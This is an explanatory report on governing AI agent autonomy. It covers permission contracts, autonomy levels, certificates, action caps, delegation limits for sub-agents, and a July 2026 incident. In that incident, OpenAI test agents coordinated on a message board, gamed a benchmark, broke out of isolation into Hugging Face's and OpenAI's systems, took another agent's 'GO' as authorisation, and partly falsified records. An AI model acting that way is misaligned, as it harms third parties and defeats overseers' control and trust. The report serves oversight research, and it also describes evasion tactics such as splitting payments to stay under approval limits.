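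*Agenra* (2026) describes a system that limits an agent's authority through a "task contract", which specifies the actions the agent may take, the resources it may act on and how many times it may do so. For example, an agent preparing a weekly report could be allowed to send one message to one named manager. The agent must stay within both the user's permissions and a separate limit set for the application. If the user allows two messages but the application allows only one, the system rejects the second message. The system checks the address in the tool call rather than relying on the agent's description of the recipient.

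In *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, written for United Nations University, Jia An Liu prefers to have the surrounding software block risky actions until a person approves them. This is stricter than telling the model to ask before it sends anything. He points out that such instructions can become less effective over a long chain of actions.

### Why reversibility matters more than the number of actions

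The number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits to a draft catalogue and gets 1% of them wrong. If each mistake costs $2 of staff time to undo, the expected cost is $20. Another agent makes a single, irreversible payment of $50,000, with a 1% chance of sending it to a fraudster. The expected loss is $500, and the worst case is $50,000. A cap of 100 actions a day would interrupt the catalogue edits but allow the payment.

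*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve every step of a long task, so reversibility should help determine when a person steps in, along with the action's risk and sensitivity. Liu argues that reversibility also matters because agents lack the understanding that often makes people hesitate before doing something they cannot undo, even when nobody has told them to stop. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* is more optimistic, arguing that techniques for managing human agents should work for AI agents too. If Liu is right, those techniques need some adjustment, because permissions written for employees often rely on their hesitating before a drastic step.

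Whether an action is reversible depends partly on whom it affects. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It got the user a booking, but it also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. Reversibility also depends on time, since a company can restore a deleted file from a backup only if somebody notices the deletion before the backup expires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and emergency shutdowns may not work at all for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

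Companies can make some actions reversible by adding a delay. A payment system can hold transfers to new payees for a day, and a mail program can keep deleted messages for a month. This gives people time to notice a mistake without stopping the agent's work. It would not help with a message containing trade secrets, which nobody can take back once a competitor has read it.

### When permitted actions add up

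The most serious objection to limits on individual powers is that actions that are harmless on their own can add up to harm. Liu imagines an agent searching for an old email. Its search script fails, so it edits the script, installs a missing component, and changes other software that conflicts with it. Eventually it decides to reinstall the whole system. Each step makes sense as a response to the one before, but together they go far beyond what the user asked for.

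Some totals are easy to check. To enforce a daily spending cap, software only has to add up the purchases so far before it allows another. But *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that if the agent can add items after the total passes the check, the limit no longer controls what the company pays.

Combinations of different powers are harder to catch. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to write calendar notes, neither of which seems risky alone. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a case in which a contact's phone number ends up in a calendar note that other people may be able to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this type of breach "cumulative", because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting an action with earlier events. A reviewer who sees the recipient's address can spot a transfer to a forbidden recipient,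 but can't tell from the address that a harmless-looking summary contains confidential invoice data.

That paper proposes a monitor that tracks where information came from. After each event, it updates a record of which files the agent copied or derived from others and who can see them. Before the agent sends a summary, the monitor traces the file back to the original invoice rows and evaluates the whole transfer. It is hard to decide what counts as derived, because a model that has read the invoices might use them in anything it writes afterwards. A monitor that treats all of that text as confidential will block a lot of ordinary work, but one that tracks only copied files will miss a paraphrase.

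The powers can also belong to different agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient because it means checking each identity's access separately. An agent with no access to payroll may still have the right to approve other agents' requests for it. He checks for such combinations before the agents start work. He arranges a company's systems as a tree, with the company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and individual resources below them. If *D* is the depth of the smallest unit containing two resources, the distance between them is 2^−(2*D*+1). Resources in different departments are therefore 1/2 apart, while two resources in the same department are at most 1/8 apart. He multiplies this distance by up to 2 if the resources are sensitive, but any pair within one department is still at most 1/4 apart.

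Parisel then links two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. In both cases, their combined powers must also span at least a distance chosen by the company. If the company sets that distance at 1/2, only agents whose combined powers cross departments are linked. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the powers of every agent it can influence through these links. Parisel presents the result as a map of possible exposure and does not claim that every link lets one agent command another. If most of a company's agents can message each other, the map may show so many links that it does little to help the company decide which permissions to remove.

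An inspector can easily see what an agent may do directly, but it is much harder to work out what the agent could do by combining permissions or getting other agents to act. This complicates Tsipursky's claim that authority is easy to observe. Parisel cites a classic computer security result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that it is generally difficult to decide whether someone could acquire a given right through a series of permitted steps. Engineers can make the question easier by keeping the system simple, for instance by forbidding agents from passing on permissions.

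Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found that the two main unresolved gaps are limits on accumulated effects and enforcement while an agent is running. Accumulated effects are even harder to limit when the agents belong to different owners. If 1,000 agents may each spend $5,000 a day, together they can spend $5 million a day without any of them breaking its limit. A single company can cap the total through its bank account. Across an economy, somebody would have to count the agents and add up what they are allowed to do, which rules written for each agent separately do not require.

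## How a threshold for autonomy could be defined and enforced

To apply one limit to the agents of many companies, a regulator would need an agreed way to tell when an agent has too much autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much of a program the model controls. Other researchers have proposed thresholds based on the person's role, on the permission an organisation gives, or on quantities such as the number of actions an agent takes alone. The choice of threshold can change which of two agents needs the stricter limit.

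### Levels based on the person's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, in which the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as summarising a web page. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives opinions while the agent leads, but may have no way to edit its work directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to take a consequential step. An observer can read the agent's logs but can control it only by switching it off.

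These levels apply to any kind of work, but the user's role doesn't indicate what is at stake. The user can be an observer whether an agent is renaming holiday photos or trading shares. The difference between the top two levels may also be slight. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs its user's approval first, and conclude that the risks are similar if a simple approval is all the second agent needs.

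### Levels adapted from driving

Scales of automation are much older than today's agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to help companies sort their agents by risk, and it traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. The best-known modern version, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), runs from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions.

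*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale to agents. At level 1 an agent can do a single task by itself, and at level 2 it can do several while a person stays ready to take control. At level 3 it does most of the work but relies on a person for critical decisions. At level 4 it can do everything alone in certain circumstances and works under human oversight in all others, and at level 5 it has no oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject level 5 as a goal unless the system's effects are fully contained and its capabilities are aligned and significantly limited.

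Level 4 makes sense for cars because driving is a single task with familiar dangers, and a manufacturer can specify where and when the car may drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather. An office agent may do hundreds of tasks, so somebody would have to write out the permitted circumstances for each deployment, and a regulator would learn little from the level number alone.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure consequences on a separate scale, efficacy, which combines the size of an agent's impact with the type of environment. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. One with a small impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it works through human intermediaries and 3 if it acts directly on physical objects. An agent with almost complete control scores 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The scale is hard to apply to software agents such as a payment agent, which needs no human intermediary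 but changes bank records rather than physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could refine them.

### Permission kept apart from capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that scales modelled on driving often mix what a system can do with what it is allowed to do. They work at ExxonMobil, where reviewers need to approve many different AI projects. Their scheme rates capability and permission separately. Capability runs from C1, for a model that recognises patterns, to C5, for a system that could run an entire operation. A system's capability level limits how high its "Allowed Autonomy Level" can be, on a scale from A1 to A5.

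At A1, a person uses the agent for one small task at a time. At A2, the agent gives advice and people carry out every action. At A3, the agent acts under supervision, and a person must approve its actions unless they are reversible or the company has a way to mitigate the harm. At A4, people set the goals and constraints but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5, people set only policies. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the company must redesign the system.

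Both of ExxonMobil's examples have a deliberate deployment overhang, with autonomy set one level below capability. A system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data is capable of C4 work but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 written reports a year. It has C3 capability but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because a bad choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

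The crucial step in this method is deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which Zheng and colleagues leave to the company's existing questionnaires. Two companies could therefore give the same agent different levels, and sometimes they should. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, points out that permission to work autonomously in a warehouse doesn't carry over to a care home, even though the robot's capability is the same. But the levels could also differ because one company is keener to deploy, and a regulator could not tell why they differed from the levels alone.

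*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats the level of autonomy as only one part of an agent's authority. It defines five levels for trading software, from A0 to A4. An A0 agent observes, an A1 agent analyses and proposes trades, and an A2 agent trades only after a person approves. An A3 agent can trade alone within set limits, and an A4 agent can also delegate to other agents. Separate limits cover, for example, the value of an order, the number of orders and the loss in a day. In one example, any order above $20,000 needs human approval, even if the agent has general permission to trade alone. Shajari does not claim that these levels suit other fields.

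### Counting actions, hours and dollars

A regulator could limit something measurable instead of assigning levels of autonomy. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025), who is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, proposes capping the number of actions an agent may take in a row without a person. Existing rules often use the computing power spent on training as a proxy for danger, which can miss agents that gain much of their skill from computation while they run. Software can record what an agent does, even though nobody can observe everything about the world in which it operates.

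In the simplest version of the rule, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries a very low risk. Developers would rule out inherently dangerous actions beforehand, so the limit on consecutive actions deals with individually harmless actions that cause harm in combination. An agent that reaches the limit could consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

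"Every sequence" is a very demanding standard. An agent that chooses among 20 possible actions has 20^10, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of ten actions, and testers could try only a tiny fraction of them. A regulator would have to accept a record of ordinary use without serious incidents instead. If it required just one week of evidence before adding each action, raising the cap from 1 action to 400 would take more than seven and a half years. Osogami says he intends his proposal to slow the expansion of agents' autonomy, which makes it an explicit form of pacing.

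The result also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting steps that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, rather than each word the model generates. But one call could run a script that changes 400 files. Developers would define the actions and how to count them, so they could keep the number low by bundling many steps into one. Osogami responds that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. That test would exclude an agent with an unrestricted terminal.

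A time limit would be a simpler threshold. A regulator could require agents to stop after, say, two hours without human contact, though a fast agent can do far more in that time than a slow one.

A limit on the value at stake works well for payments but is harder to apply to a leaked document. The share of an agent's actions that are irreversible can be misleading, because an agent can lower it by doing more harmless work. If an agent makes one irreversible payment and 399 edits that staff can undo, only 0.25% of its actions are irreversible, whether the payment is for $10 or $1 million. The total value of irreversible actions would be a better measure.

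### Two agents compared

Suppose a shop uses two agents that work without consulting anyone. The owner can read their logs and switch them off. An editing agent makes 400 small corrections to product descriptions between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The shop keeps every earlier version, and staff can undo a bad edit for about $5. A payment agent sends a supplier $80,000 in a single transfer. The transfer takes a few seconds, and the bank cannot recall it.

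| Threshold | Editing agent | Payment agent | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's role | Observer | Observer | Neither |
| Level adapted from driving | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Allowed Autonomy Level needed | A3, if a morning review counts as supervision | A4 | Payment agent |
| Approval above $20,000 | Not needed | Needed | Payment agent |
| Actions in a row | 400 | 1 | Editing agent |
| Time without human contact | 8 hours | A few seconds | Editing agent |
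| Value at stake | Up to $2,000 | $80,000 | Payment agent |
| Share of irreversible actions | 0% | 100% | Payment agent |

A cap of 50 consecutive actions would interrupt the catalogue edits described earlier but not the $50,000 payment, while a rule requiring approval for payments above $20,000 would stop only the payment. Banning agents that leave the user as an observer would stop both, so someone would have to supervise the edits to product descriptions overnight. If the shop then added an approval button for the payment, the payment agent would rank as less autonomous than the editing agent on Feng's scale, even if the owner pressed the button without looking.

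The shop's payment agent needs the stricter limit. *Delegation Rights* (2026) supports this ranking. It proposes stricter certification for agents that take action than for those that only process information, and stricter still if the action is irreversible, involves significant money or could harm third parties.

Osogami could fairly reply that he isn't trying to prevent a shop's losses. An agent that can take hundreds of steps can work around obstacles and combine its powers in ways a single transfer doesn't allow. Capping the length of an action sequence may therefore help limit long-range plans, even though length is a poor measure of everyday financial risk. A regulator concerned about both could require approval for an irreversible action above a certain value or a review after a certain number of actions, whichever came first.

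### How an autonomy certificate would work

Whatever level of autonomy a regulator allows, someone has to verify that an agent stays within it. Feng and colleagues propose doing this with "autonomy certificates", digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit like METR, or a company, would issue the certificates. They compare the scheme most closely to Cloudflare's, which offers security certificates to websites that meet basic requirements.

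The developer would give the issuer a working agent to test privately, along with an "autonomy case". This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. It resembles a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would then run its own tests. If the agent failed, the developer would have to change it or improve the case.

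Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark, such as 90% of the tasks, and first runs the agent alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving advice, until the agent reaches the mark. Its level depends on how much help it needs to pass.

This method measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but a certificate has to show how much the agent will do without help. An incompetent agent that never stops to ask for help could fail alone, pass with a lot of assistance and receive a low autonomy level, yet still act alone, and badly, once deployed. Issuers would therefore also need to test whether agents stop when they should. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would require more test scenarios and a higher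 pass mark at each higher level, though it presents this as a design rule rather than a proven result.

The certificate would be stored in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could look it up. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent is about to give part of a job to a supplier's agent. If the supplier's agent has a level 2 certificate, the purchasing agent should expect frequent exchanges and a chance to take over. If the certificate is level 5, the purchasing agent could only watch the work or shut it down. The shop could program its agent to refuse to work with any agent certified above a certain level. Feng and colleagues expect developers to use certificates to avoid unworkable combinations, such as a group of level 1 agents all waiting for instructions.

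Anyone reading the certificate also needs to know that it is genuine and still describes the running agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a signed record containing the agent's identity, capability tier, test scores, auditor, certification date and expiry conditions. Shajari's scheme records a digest of the model, a short code that changes if the model's files change. Comparing digests would reveal a substituted model, and the same method could work for prompts and tool lists.

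Changes to the agent's specifications or environment can void its certificate. Feng and colleagues give two examples: a new tool that can alter a database, and a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to apply again, though the issuer could handle minor changes faster. It is hard to say in advance which changes are minor. Adding a second search engine might not affect the agent's level, but deleting just the words "ask before you send anything" from a prompt could raise it.

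Certificates, like the Autonomy Passport, have the weakness that customers can add tools after the developer gets the agent certified. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* points out that there is also no formal protocol for suspending or revoking certificates, or for what an agent should do in the meantime. An agent halfway through moving a customer database might do more damage by stopping at once than by finishing.

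### What makes a threshold enforceable

Software can reliably enforce a limit only if it can detect when an agent reaches it. The amount of a payment, the number of tool calls and the time since the last approval are all easy to record. A limit on "consequential actions" is much harder to apply, and Feng and colleagues treat it as an open question whether agents can reliably identify such actions. A company can avoid this problem by listing them in advance. *Delegation Rights* similarly recommends turning a general limit on risk into requirements that an auditor can check for each task. For example, an agent permitted to compare products could not pay for one, and an agent permitted to summarise messages could not send them.

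A clear trigger also makes it easier to stay just below the limit. The shop's agent could avoid a $20,000 approval rule by splitting its bill, unless the rule also covered the day's total. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how companies may deploy agents, says that authorisation should cover the order of actions, simultaneous actions, and the total exposure they create.

An agent could evade a cap on actions in the same way. It could stop after 50 edits and start a new run with the counter at zero, or pass the other 350 to sub-agents. The count should therefore cover the whole task, across all runs and agents. Osogami proposes counting the joint actions of cooperating agents, but he has no solution for agents that contribute to the same result by chance.

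Enforcement also needs someone to hold responsible. Osogami would have the developer or deployer file three things with a regulator: a list of the actions the agent may take alone, the maximum number it may take in a row and how to count them, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator could then penalise a company that broke the limit. "Developer or deployer" doesn't settle who is responsible when both have shaped the agent. One option would be to hold the developer responsible for the agent it certified and the deployer responsible for any tools it added. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar principle inside a company, which should give an agent no more autonomy than the company is prepared to answer for.

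Liu's case for technical blocks over instructions also applies to a cap on actions. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because developers have built the limit into its objective. But he also lists reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. It would be safer for the scaffold to keep the count and refuse any call beyond the limit. *A2AS* (2025) describes "behavior certificates" that work this way. Software loads a list of permissions alongside the agent and enforces them as it runs, for example by letting the agent read certain files but not write to any. Organisations can sign these certificates themselves, so a signature does not prove that an outsider has inspected the agent.

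Even a good technical block cannot detect whether a person has thought about an approval. If the shop's owner checked the 400 edits in batches of 50, at one minute per edit, each batch would take 50 minutes and the whole job 6 hours and 40 minutes. She could instead click "continue" after two seconds on each batch, and a log that recorded only approvals would look the same. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy. They also allow the user to be another AI system, so a rule meant to keep people involved must require the approver to be a person.

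Better design can prevent some empty approvals, although people may still approve actions without reading carefully. The approval screen can show the payee and the amount, and the system can cancel the approval if either changes. It can also prevent one click from approving a long list of unrelated actions.

Model updates are easier to manage when the limit is enforced outside the model. An agent that asks before paying only because of an instruction in its prompt might stop asking when its model is replaced, but if the payment system requires approval, the new model has to wait for it too. A new tool with its own bank credential could still bypass that system, so a company would have to review every added tool as well as every new model.

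*Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents should lose autonomy automatically when their results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade. Shajari goes further and would reduce an agent's authority when conditions change, even if the agent has not. A trading agent tested in calm markets might have to seek approval for its orders during a crash, because the earlier tests no longer show that it can trade safely.

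His system also catches out-of-date approvals by numbering each version of an agent's authority. Suppose the system authorises an order under version 41 and queues it, and new evidence then leads to a lower trading limit under version 42. The system checks the number before sending the order and rejects it. Shajari's prototype did this in tests, but he designed both the software and the tests, and the broker was simulated. An outside broker that didn't check version numbers might still accept an old order. The system also cannot respond to changes it has not detected. If a supplier replaced the model without notice, the agent could keep the authority that the previous model had earned.

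## Limits on agents that create and direct other agents

An agent can get around a cap on its own actions by handing work to other agents. Developers now sell software in which one agent can start many others, so a cap on autonomy also has to cover how many agents one request can start, what each may do, and whether a person can stop them all.

### How one agent starts another

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and directs. To start one, the parent agent makes a tool call that contains a written task. The scaffold then opens a new session with its own instructions and tools, often running the same model, and returns the result to the parent. If the sub-agent also has the tool for starting agents, it can start agents of its own. The sequence from the person who made the request to the agent that finally acts is called a delegation chain.

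Developers want sub-agents for speed and focus. Anthropic's documentation recommends them for running analyses in parallel and for giving each subtask its own context, the text a model can use at one time. An agent normally plans and carries out a job in a single context. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* explains that this works well for many programming tasks but can break down on long ones. A separate agent can also check finished work. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests getting a second opinion from one before committing code, because familiarity with the code can hide its faults.

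Suppose a shop wants an agent to check the labels of 125 products against the suppliers' documents. At ten minutes per product, a single agent would need almost 21 hours. It could instead start five agents, one for each department. Each department agent could start five more, one for each product category, and each category agent could start five more, one for each product. The 125 product agents would finish in about ten minutes, plus the time the other agents spend dividing up the work and collecting the results.

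Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can handle jobs of this size by having the model write a script that starts and coordinates the sub-agents, as Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes. The script holds the plan and the intermediate results, so the model's context needs to hold only the final answer.

Public figures on how many agents developers run together come mostly from single projects. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that Jarred Sumner used the feature to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. The new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests but was not yet in production. A guide from Inventive HQ puts the June 2026 limit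 for a single run much lower, at 16 agents at a time and 1,000 in total. At 16 at a time, the shop's 125 product checks would take eight rounds, or 80 minutes. The largest recent number comes from OpenAI, which ran tens of thousands of agents in one test in July 2026 but intended them to work separately.

### What changes when agents direct agents

People can't approve the actions of so many agents without losing the time they hoped to save. If each of the shop's 156 agents asked for ten approvals, and each approval took a minute, the owner would spend 26 hours on them, longer than one agent would need to check every label. Software or other agents therefore do much of the approving.

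Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot then becomes the user of a specialist medical agent. If the specialist needs clarification, it asks the chatbot, and the person may never learn that it asked. Similarly, the shop's owner directs one agent and might see none of the requests that the other 155 send to the agents above them.

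Claude Code can start a run of agents without a person's approval. In its command-line version, users may see the run's planned phases and a request for permission to begin. According to Anthropic, sessions without an interactive screen never show that request, and a saved rule or a model that reviews the call can approve the run instead. Users can also turn on a setting called ultracode, which lets the model decide when a task needs many agents.

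Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose the shop's owner asks the first agent to correct out-of-date labels. A department agent shortens this to "remove out-of-date labels", and a product agent deletes an allergy warning. Each agent followed the instruction it received, and no person wrote the instruction that led to the deletion. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), which draws on interviews with people at AI companies and research organisations, describes the division of liability between the companies involved in such systems as unsettled.

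One of Mohanty's interviewees describes the danger of long chains as the probability of an error multiplied by the number of steps. Strictly, that product is the expected number of errors. If each of 156 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, the shop should expect 1.56 mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^156, or about 79%. The 79% figure assumes the mistakes are independent. Copies of one model may all misread the same label in the same way, and then a check by another copy adds little protection.

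### Limiting the number of agents

The simplest limit is to remove the tool for starting agents. The shop would then wait 21 hours for its label checks and lose the independent reviewer. A milder rule lets the main agent start sub-agents but stops those sub-agents from starting their own. Claude Code worked this way until June 2026. According to a guide from Kno2gether, the change came on 9 June, when Anthropic announced that chains of agents could run up to five layers deep. Anthropic's documentation still described nested sub-agents as impossible then, so a company that relied on it would have wrongly believed that its sub-agents couldn't start others.

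Limits on depth and on the number of children per agent together cap the total number of agents. If each agent may start *b* others, and the chain may extend *d* layers below the first agent, the largest possible total is 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. With five children per agent, the maximum is six agents for one layer below the first and 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 for three.

| Children per agent | Layers below the first | Most agents | Most they can spend at $100 each |
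|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | $600 |
| 5 | 2 | 31 | $3,100 |
| 4 | 3 | 85 | $8,500 |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | $15,600 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,906 | $390,600 |

Removing one layer from the shop's tree leaves 31 agents, while giving each agent one fewer child leaves 85. A regulator who wanted to keep the total small would therefore do better to limit depth first.

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, uses both limits. Agents at the lowest permitted layer do not get the tools for starting others, and by default each agent can have at most five active children. This cap prevents a sudden surge of agents but does not limit the total, because a parent can replace a child as soon as it finishes. If each child works for ten minutes, a parent with five places can run 720 children in a day.

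A ceiling on the total number of agents closes that gap. Claude Code's limit of 1,000 agents per run was meant to stop a runaway loop, but a user could start a second run. To hold across runs, a ceiling would have to cover every agent working for the same person, whichever product started it. A developer can count the sessions that use its own models, but if the person also uses agents from two other developers, the three companies would have to share their counts. Even then, a business with 200 employees could run 200 times as many agents as the ceiling allows one person.

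### Limiting what the agents can do together

A sub-agent should not be able to do anything its parent could not. Shajari states this condition precisely, writing *A* ⪯ *B* when authority *A* is no more permissive than authority *B* in any respect, so that *B* allows every action that *A* allows. He uses the relation to keep an agent within limits set by a person, but software could apply the same test each time one agent hands work to another. If every handover passes the test, no sub-agent can hold a power that the person withheld from the first agent.

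Sometimes neither of two agents has strictly more authority than the other. Suppose the parent can spend $100 and read supplier documents, and a proposed sub-agent can spend only $20 but can also edit the shop's live website. The rule would reject the sub-agent because the parent can't edit the website. Claude Code roughly follows this principle. According to Anthropic, its built-in sub-agents inherit the parent's permission rules, and most have fewer tools.

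Instructions need limits, as tools do, because an agent might otherwise gain authority just by being told it has it. When a Claude Code script writes a task for a sub-agent, the model that reviews the sub-agent's actions does not count that text as a request from the user. Similarly, the keyword that starts a large run works only when a person types it, not when it appears in a scheduled task or an incoming comment.

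A rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it has does not limit total spending. If the first agent may spend $100 and gives each descendant the same limit, every handover follows the rule, yet 156 agents may together spend $15,600. A single shared limit keeps the total at $100 however many agents there are. The software enforcing it has to reserve the money before each payment. Otherwise, two agents could each see $60 remaining and spend $50 at the same moment, exceeding the limit.

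A parent could also divide its $100 among its children, with $20 for each department. That prevents one faulty agent from spending the whole fund, but one department can run out while another has money left. In Claude Code, agents share the user's usage limit. If a run reaches that limit, the affected agents usually wait and no new ones start. The run resumes automatically after the limit resets, so the pause saves money but doesn't involve a person.

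An action can be traced back to a person only if each agent has its own identity and a record of which agent started it. OpenClaw records each session's role and scope of control at the start. According to Claude Fast, a site about Claude Code, Anthropic began tracking agents' identity and descent before it allowed sub-agents to start others. This was the right order, because nobody could tell from a log of 156 agents under one name which one deleted the allergy warning.

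The last limit is a stop command that reaches an agent and all the agents below it, since children that run as separate processes can keep running after their parent stops. When a user stops a run in Claude Code, it stays on the screen while any of its agents are still running, and a second stop command signals them again. The software will not restart the run until they have all exited. Stopping the run does not undo changes the agents have already made to files.

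A more dependable design would give each agent a permission that expires unless something renews it. If permissions last five minutes and each parent renews its children's, a stop at the top could take 15 minutes to reach the third layer. If one central service renews every permission, the stop would take at most five minutes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented case of agents working together without permission, the agents were launched by OpenAI rather than by other agents. In July 2026, the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026)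 describes how they worked together anyway. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents could reach. Others found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents were using the service as a message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours to read them. Roughly 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined it.

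Much of this began with impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but in their reasoning they assumed that the grader would notice. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check whether the agents had done the tasks, so breaking into another company could not have raised their scores.

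An informal hierarchy formed on the board. One agent with a large remaining budget issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

Agents also took the place of people who should have given approval. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it identified the action as unauthorised in its reasoning. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. In a separate case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and left.

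The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. It later isolated the research model behind most of the attack, delayed large training runs, and began requiring monitoring when its stronger models are tested using tools.

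OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but the staff who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but they list serious limits on what they could establish. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained records that agents had partly falsified. There was too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It often managed large trees of sub-agents. Its reports ran to more than a thousand pages and contained errors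 that the investigators did not catch for some time. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without it, so a ban on sub-agents would have hindered the investigation too.

### Which limits would have applied

A ban on starting sub-agents would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's researchers started the agents themselves. Under a depth limit, each agent would have counted as the first in its own chain. A tree of 1,200 agents has 1,199 links between parents and children, and software can record or restrict each one. When 1,200 agents share a board, any agent can write to any other, which makes 719,400 possible pairs.

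A ceiling on the number of agents would have applied, since OpenAI was running so many at once. Smaller batches would have given each agent fewer others to find, but would also have slowed the test. However, messages could outlast the agents that wrote them. OpenAI had erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the affected service, and agents in the next round of tests were communicating again within about 20 hours. After 13 July, a later group found the surviving board and adopted methods that earlier agents had left there.

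Giving each agent a separate budget did little to contain the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to one with the same task and far more budget left. Coordinators also recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin those agents' own chances, choosing ones that were close to their budget limits. A shared budget for the whole test would have capped the joint effort, but tens of thousands of agents doing legitimate work would need a large one, and the attack could have stayed within it.

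A rule that authority can only shrink as one agent passes it to another does not cover access that agents gain by breaking in. The related rule about instructions is more relevant, because under it a "GO" from another agent would not have counted as permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a check outside the model would still have to catch the cases that training misses.

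Better identification would have helped the victim. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had developed their own identity system after one mistakenly posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys for signing messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that a person had authorised either.

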